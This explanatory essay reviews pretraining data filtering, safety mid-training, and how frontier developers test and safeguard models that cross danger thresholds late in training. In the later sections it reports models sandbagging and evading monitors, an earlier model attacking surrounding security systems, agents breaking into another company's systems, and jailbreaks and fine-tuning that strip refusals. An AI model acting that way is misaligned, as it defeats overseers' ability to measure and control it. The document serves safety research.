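All these comparisons measure how quickly a model relearns, which depends on more than the knowledge it retains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the scale of some weights can make the same model relearn faster or slower.

These weights belong to the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 doesn't change the products or the model's answers. But fine-tuning adjusts the query and key weights separately, so the rescaled model learns at a different speed.

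A simplified case with one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$ shows why. A small step of gradient descent changes their product by about

$$\Delta(qk) \approx -\eta\, g\,(q^2+k^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ measures how strongly the model's error depends on the product. If $q$ is 4 and $k$ is 1, the sum of squares is 17. Rescaling them to 8 and 0.5 raises it to 64.25, so the product changes almost four times as fast. Rescaling them to 2 and 2 lowers it to 8, so the product changes less than half as fast. The product itself is 4 in all three cases.

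Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and one with the cruder filter. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 biology questions from WMDP and tested them on another 100:

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
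| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model's weights made it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model so much that it appeared more resistant than the filtered one on most of these measures, although nobody had removed any of its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to fine-tuning once the scale of the weights is taken into account.

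The experiment is too limited to establish that. It used only 293 updates on benchmark questions, compared with up to 10,000 steps on biology documents in the original study, and repeated each test three times. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model on new questions, but the gap is uncertain because there were so few questions and runs. The researchers did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, so they did not compare both models at their fastest. They acknowledge that the result applies to these runs and this amount of training. They say the result limits what removing information can guarantee but does not show that filtering is useless.

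Their mathematical argument for this limit is more general. Suppose a model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by a single weight that starts at zero, and the right answer is the input itself. At first the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the right answer, but one step of gradient descent can raise the weight to 1 and make every answer correct. A filtered language model that still knows ordinary biology could be in a similar position.

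Rosati and colleagues also rescaled a small model that had unlearned two categories of news story, and it then relearned them in 25 steps instead of 280. This was a single run, but it is a reason to be careful with relearning tests, which often use speed to judge whether an ability was only hidden. The Wikipedia result from *Deep Ignorance* seems less vulnerable to this objection, because rescaling can help a model learn faster from its training text but can't supply biology that the text doesn't contain.

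Another experiment changed the order of the training data without removing any. A small model trained on the same block of data for one task, placed at different points among its other training data. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task afterwards. Knowledge from early in a run may therefore be somewhat slower to recover, even if the developer never tries to remove it.

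### When to introduce safety data

Filtering seems to work less well for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier models whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, and some examples of bad behaviour in training may help it learn what to avoid.

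Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the beginning, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. Until then, the models trained only on text rated safe. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refused a request. In some runs, a special marker also labelled harmful text. Another model trained on safe text throughout.

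When the models generated text in the usual way, starting the mitigation 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training produced the safest base models. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The middle starting points also did best after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best.

The results were different with SafeBeam, which generates text by considering several continuations and dropping those most likely to lead to the harmful-text marker. Introducing the safety data at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant. But starting at 20 or 60 per cent still made the model better at resisting prompts that a search algorithm had optimised to break its safety training.

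So introducing safety data earlier does not always make a model safer, but this does not justify leaving it until post-training. Even the model that first received safety data 60 per cent of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens of pretraining left, several times as much as many models receive in post-training.

The experiment also can't fully separate timing from quantity, since models that started earlier saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. But the same pattern could appear if there were an ideal amount of safety data and the earliest start exceeded it. A test that gave every model the same amount would be more convincing.

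### Keeping safety through later training

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared a safety-pretrained model with an ordinary one of the same size. Both went through the same safety post-training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. The fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on the ordinary model by 11.58 percentage points, while the safety-pretrained model remained largely safe. However, the safety-pretrained model had much weaker general abilities than the ordinary one.

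They then tried to transfer this durability to the ordinary model. The ordinary model answered prompts about safety, and training moved its probability for each token towards the safety-pretrained model's. After the same post-training and mathematics fine-tuning, its attack success rate rose by only 5 points. It also scored 48.2 per cent on general tests, against 27.4 per cent for the safety-pretrained model.

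This complicates the case for early mitigation, because the ordinary model acquired some of the durability after it had finished pretraining. The method still depended on a model pretrained for safety, but developers would not have to repeat that pretraining for every new model. Shang and colleagues also used the small safety-pretrained model to improve Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

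Pretraining can also teach a model to check its own output. Li and colleagues inserted a short verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each passage of the training text in their artificial world of drugs, and the model learned to stop when it judged its own answer unsafe. Attacks then succeeded 7.6 and 2.2 per cent of the time in the two tests, far less often than with filtering alone, and accuracy on safe questions did not fall. The models with and without verdicts trained on the same filtered material, so the verdicts probably changed the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

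### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. Some researchers worry that these teach models that AI systems are expected to behave badly. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on synthetic documents in which an AI chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI increased misbehaviour, while documents about aligned AI might reduce it. Models trained on documents about aligned AI chose the aligned action about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

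OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger scale in March 2026. Its researchers used a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, another on the same number of negative documents, and a third on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

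On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. In more realistic tests, most of the effect disappeared. The three copies' average results on tests in which they acted as agents, for example by writing code, did not differ significantly.

Results in ordinary conversation were odder, because both sets of documents made the model at least as well behaved as the copy that had seen neither. The negative documents worked better than the positive ones on one test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail. This may be because reading about any kind of AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning.

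The results are similar to those of Hu and colleagues, who found that the effects of documents about reward hacking mostly faded after realistic post-training. OpenAI tested only one kind of document, used relatively few tokens and introduced all of them after pretraining, so its results do not rule out that early training can shape propensities. Its researchers suggest that earlier or more varied documents might have a more lasting effect. They also did not check whether the documents had made the models better at recognising tests.

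### Safety mid-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained more durable results by training models to reason about safety. They started with 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each prompt, the base model wrote a structured document covering the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of answering, followed by its reasoning and an answer. A second model checked this material, and they trained the base model on the roughly 200 million tokens that passed.

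They tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and two smaller Llama models. The table gives the share of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, that succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples:

| Extra training before fine-tuning | Half the fine-tuning examples about safety | No safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% |
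| Rewritten web pages and refusals | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Documents from Tice and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The documents from Tice and colleagues helped when the fine-tuning included safety examples but gave no advantage otherwise. Safety mid-training retained most of its effect in both cases. Its effect also lasted better through reinforcement learning. Leaving safety out of reinforcement learning made the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model 13.2 points less safe, compared with 1.4 points for the model with safety mid-training.

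Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the training stage mattered by using the same reasoning examples at different stages. Using them directly for supervised fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 22.8 per cent, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas using them for mid-training reduced it to 7.5 per cent.

This difference may have little to do with timing. Both models started from the same base, so the examples seem to have come straight after pretraining in both cases. The mid-training may have worked better because it used a different learning rate or trained the model to predict every token, including those in the prompt. If so, developers could make some post-training more durable by changing how they do it.

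The mix of examples also mattered. When all the prompts were harmful, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused far too many harmless requests. A mix with 25 per cent harmful prompts gave the best balance. Zhao and colleagues mainly tested whether safety survived ordinary training, so their results are weaker evidence about whether it would survive an attacker deliberately training the model to be harmful.

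### From small models to frontier models

Most of these models are tiny by commercial standards. DeepSeek-V3 has almost 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Deep Ignorance*:

| Experiment | Largest model | Training used to test the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 300 million tokens of biology |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical papers |
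| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medical papers |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Instruction training, then school mathematics |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 billion | About 10,000 examples, or reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning |

For knowledge, the trends with model size are encouraging. Token filtering and DETER both gained a larger advantage over other methods as models grew, and a frontier model seems unlikely to reliably recall detailed facts that were completely absent from its training data. But these trends come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models also needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, regardless of the method.

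Frontier models can also make up for what was filtered out of their training data in ways that small models cannot, by searching the web, using long technical documents and working out missing steps from related knowledge. Filtering is therefore likely to work better for a rare laboratory technique than for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills that a developer wants to keep. Even in biology, a filtered frontier model might know less but still be almost as useful to someone who can supply the right papers.

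It is harder to predict how well early training for safer propensities would work at the frontier. OpenAI ran the most realistic test and found little lasting effect. Zhao and colleagues had much better results, but their models went through far less subsequent training than a typical reasoning model. Their examples also taught the model how to respond to harmful requests, while OpenAI's documents mostly described how other AI systems behave. Putting a model with safety mid-training through OpenAI's reasoning training would help show which difference matters more.

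## What this means when a danger threshold is crossed late in a run

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, when the developer has no model to test. But developers often discover that a model is dangerous only after most of its training is done. By then, the quickest measures left are to suppress the dangerous ability or limit who can use it. Whether these measures are good enough depends mostly on who might misuse the model.

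### How company frameworks work

The largest developers have published frameworks that set out their capability thresholds, the tests for them and the safeguards that a crossing triggers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

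The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who can bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

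These promises have become more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

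Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure and calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Some of this is now law. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

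### Why developers find out late

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. This is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Suppose one test comes partway through a run and the next comes at the end, after effective compute has grown by a factor of $m$. If training methods stay the same during the run, the share of the run's computation between the two tests is

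$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

With $m$ at 4, 75 per cent of the computation falls between the last two tests. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 44 days, so on that timetable a developer might test the model on day 11 and not again until day 44. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, but this run would fit between two such tests. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling, which would still leave half the computation between the last two tests.

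To allow for this, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the real threshold, aiming for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. Suppose the model falls just short of the warning level on day 11. By day 44 it has had four times as much training, but it would not reach the real threshold until day 66. The buffer should prevent the model from crossing the threshold unnoticed during pretraining. But the developer still gets its first warning on the last day of pretraining, and the remaining margin has to cover whatever post-training adds.

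The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities grow predictably with computation. In an October 2024 policy update, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques (collected in Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and thought the risk was small while abilities improved fairly smoothly. Abilities can improve much less smoothly under reinforcement learning, as the sudden jump in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed.

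Effective compute is also hard to measure in post-training. Anthropic proposed tracking it through measures such as how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning does not directly train for that, so this training could add a dangerous ability without producing a measured fourfold increase. Testing every three months was meant to catch such improvements, but Anthropic later found that the schedule forced its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer.

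The current policy does not require testing at fixed compute intervals. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds. None of these deadlines depends on how far a training run has progressed, so a model could complete all its pretraining between two reports. Anthropic may well test more often, but the policy does not require it to test on a schedule.

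OpenAI's framework ties most testing to deployment, but OpenAI will also test a saved version during development if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

More frequent tests would narrow the gap, but they are expensive. Anthropic warned in 2023 that serious tests can take a long time and will probably require fine-tuning. A model tested partway through training may also seem less capable than it will after post-training.

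### Testing a version that does not refuse

A developer can also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold because the model refuses to answer the test questions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that RLHF safeguards could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training. It therefore defined its ASL-3 threshold by what a model could do after post-training that cost up to 1 per cent of the total training cost, and concluded that safeguards based on fine-tuning were probably irrelevant to whether a model crossed it. A model also counted as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training, such as after pretraining but before RLHF.

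This definition fits the evidence that late safety training mostly suppresses abilities, but the 1 per cent limit could miss abilities that need more training to bring out. DeepSeek-V3's post-training would have stayed within the limit, but the much longer reinforcement learning for R1 would have exceeded it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed limit with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from an attacker.

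OpenAI's framework calls for using the best available tools to test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It also calls for fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Even then, the framework treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how much refusals can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of four biology tests. The first is the model's ordinary score, and the second counts every refusal as a right answer:

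| Test | Warning level | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra exceeds the warning level on the test of practical knowledge depends on which score is used. Its ordinary score corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60. It refused or did not fully answer another 16 questions, which the adjusted score counts as right. Guessing at random among the four options would probably have got about four of those 16 right, for a total score of 70 per cent. If Astra had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, its score would have been about 86 per cent. The true figure could therefore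 be on either side of the warning level, and OpenAI treated it as above.

Testing a version of the model that answers the questions would be better. Developers call this a "helpful-only" model because it is trained to be helpful but skips the usual safety training. In OpenAI's three new tests of Critical biological ability, the helpful-only model did slightly better than the ordinary version on two and slightly worse on the other, and neither version reached the warning level on any. The mixed results suggest that the two models can differ in more than their refusals, so a developer should not assume that the helpful-only version is always more capable.

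Developers have good reason to publish results from both before and after mitigation. The ordinary score gives some idea of what users can get from the model without trying to bypass its safeguards. The score without refusals is more relevant to someone who can bypass them, and the gap between the two shows how much the developer relies on suppression. Either score can mislead on its own when a developer strengthens its safety training, because more refusals lower the ordinary score even if the model knows as much as before, and raise a score adjusted to count refusals as right answers. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores to this kind of safety training.

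Even with its refusals removed, a model might "sandbag", meaning deliberately do badly on a test. In experiments where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### What developers did in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic's plans for these safeguards, described in October 2024, included access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers as the model writes, slower and more thorough monitoring, a process for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and stronger protection for the weights. These measures don't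 change what the model knows, unless the response to a jailbreak involves retraining it.

OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the extra testing, safeguards and security it was preparing. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology, again as a precaution. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

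Astra was a harder case because OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical while it was still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level after tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

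OpenAI had already paused some training for a different reason. AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

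The evidence for the Critical designation was strong but not uniform. In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and worked out how to exploit them in 29 hours. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version, which had more protections. It also took control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore take judgement even after extensive testing.

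OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first announcement about it. Pretraining Olmo 3 took longer than that, so retraining a much larger model on filtered data in that time would have been very hard. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, which it described in the system card and in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Some of these mitigations changed the weights. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, respect security limits and stay within its assigned task. This training was meant to change the model's propensities, and OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to remove its hacking ability. Some of the alignment work began with the choice of pretraining data, so not all of it happened late in training.

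Other safeguards act on the model's behaviour as it happens, without changing the weights. Classifiers check for signs of misuse, and monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation being monitored.

The remaining safeguards restrict access. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated the systems that run it and limited their connections to the internet. It also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to follow with a programme for security professionals.

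This approach makes sense for an ability that OpenAI wanted to keep. Astra's skill at finding flaws also makes it useful to people who need to fix them. The Preparedness Framework states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". This is true if the safeguards hold, but they must hold for as long as anyone might have access to the model.

### Who might misuse the ability

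Whether suppression is enough depends on what an attacker can do to the model:

| Who might misuse it | What they can do | Is suppression enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A public user | Send prompts | Possibly, with classifiers, monitoring and bans |
| A customer with fine-tuning access | Train the model further through the developer's service | Not without checks on the training data and the resulting model |
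| A thief of the weights | Train the model freely and run it without classifiers | No |
| The developer's staff | Use less restricted versions, and perhaps change them | No, because some versions have no refusals |
| The model itself | Use the ability during training, testing or ordinary work | Only if the training is reliable in situations nobody tested |

Relying on suppression is easiest to justify when the concern is misuse by public users. If the developer keeps the weights private, users cannot fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer can check every exchange, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after release. The model still contains information on how to make a weapon, but that may not matter if nobody can extract it.

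Refusals alone are probably not enough. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a classifier caught 99 per cent of the harmful answers the model still gave, that chance would fall to less than 1 per cent, but it would be about 57 per cent over 1,000 attempts. The developer would therefore also need to notice and stop people who keep trying.

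Real attempts are not independent, which can make the combination much weaker. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, others can copy it. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said universal jailbreaks were more likely than theft of the weights to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. That supports putting a lot of effort into classifiers, at least for weapons that a person with modest technical skills might try to make.

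Classifiers can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. But for a closed model used only through the developer's own service, suppression combined with classifiers may well be adequate protection against misuse by the public. It would not be adequate if the developer released the model's weights, because users could run the model without the classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals.

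A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model still controls the service, so it can reject harmful training data and test the resulting model. But in many experiments a small amount of fine-tuning weakened refusals, and in some this happened even with harmless data. In 2023 Anthropic said that tests of an ASL-3 model must cover any fine-tuning service the company offers. It warned that the model might be unable to pass if customers could fine-tune it without supervision.

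Someone who steals the model's weights can ignore all the safeguards in the developer's service and work on the model for as long as they like. The developer cannot take back or update the stolen copy. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would help, but only to the extent that the removal survives determined retraining. Otherwise, protection depends on preventing the theft.

Staff can often use versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. A developer needs helpful-only models for accurate tests but must then keep them secure. OpenAI also gave one to SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology. From May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the model and that they would add little to the risk. For AI that can automate research,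 it now recommends controls that would work even against a company's chief executive.

Unlike the other threats, the model itself would not need to bypass its own refusals. The developer needs it to have no propensity to use the ability harmfully, so late training could be enough even if it removes no capability. The evidence for Astra is encouraging. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that such results do not establish how reliably the model behaves in other settings. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, so monitoring is an imperfect backup.

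### The remaining options

A developer that discovers a crossing late has several options:

| Option | Main cost | Evidence that it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier saved version | All the training since then | Good if the ability appeared recently, but similar training may bring it back |
| Retrain on filtered data | Most of pretraining | Good for specialised knowledge in small models, weaker for broad skills |
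| Unlearn, then distil into a new or damaged network | A large share of the cost of retraining | Promising in small models, limited for released ones |
| Restrict access | Lost customers and delays for legitimate users | Effective while the developer controls the model |
| Strengthen security | Engineering work, monitoring and delay | Necessary against theft, but hard to test fully |
| Act on forecasts | Precautions that may prove unnecessary | Allows time for early measures, but depends on the forecast |

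Returning to an earlier version wastes little training only if the developer knows when the ability appeared. On the Olmo 3 timetable, a developer that tested only on days 11 and 44 would have to give up 33 days of training to return to a version it knew was below the warning level. It could avoid some of this loss by saving versions during the run and testing them afterwards. With 32 saved versions, it could test the middle one, rule out half of them and repeat, finding the crossing point in five rounds. This assumes that the ability grew steadily. Each version tested would also need helpful-only training, but that should take far less compute than repeating the run.

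Similar post-training could rebuild the ability from the skills that remain, so the developer would also have to change the later training or accept a less useful model.

Retraining on filtered data is the best-supported way to remove knowledge, but also the most expensive. Distilling an unlearned model could be somewhat cheaper, judging by Lee, Foote and colleagues' small experiments. Neither option looks attractive to a company that can restrict access within days, especially if its competitors continue training. Both are also poorly suited to removing broad abilities such as hacking.

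For these reasons, a developer will usually start with access and security. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model passed the next threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The policy did not include trying to train the dangerous ability away.

A developer can introduce access and security measures quickly only if it has prepared them. Anthropic described its ASL-3 plans about seven months before it needed them, whereas OpenAI had to pause work while it moved Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's framework does call for work on safeguards to begin when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before OpenAI has formally decided that the model has crossed it.

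A crossing late in one run also gives the developer early warning about the next. A developer that finds dangerous knowledge of biology in a finished model can restrict access to that model and filter the training data for its successor. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation for training. If the alternative were to repeat the whole run later, filtering would save computation on average even if the chance of a repeat were only about 1 in 100. This estimate ignores the value of harmless knowledge that the filter removes, and a developer might never choose to retrain. But it suggests that a forecast of danger need not be very certain to justify an early measure that takes little computation.

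Anthropic's threshold for automated research explicitly allows for forecasts. It can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, more computation and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by nine in a year. Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective compute by 81.

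In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not have to wait for a finished model to pass a particular test. The July policy's measures for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development that other AI systems analyse for problems, and systematic tests of the models' propensities. They do not include removing the models' ability to do AI research, which Anthropic uses in its own work.

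Acting on a forecast gives a developer more options, but the forecast can be wrong in either direction. Anthropic has redefined this threshold several times and says it has been difficult to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. A forecast of general progress is also little help in deciding which documents to filter. A developer would need a more specific prediction, such as which laboratory techniques its next model is likely to learn.
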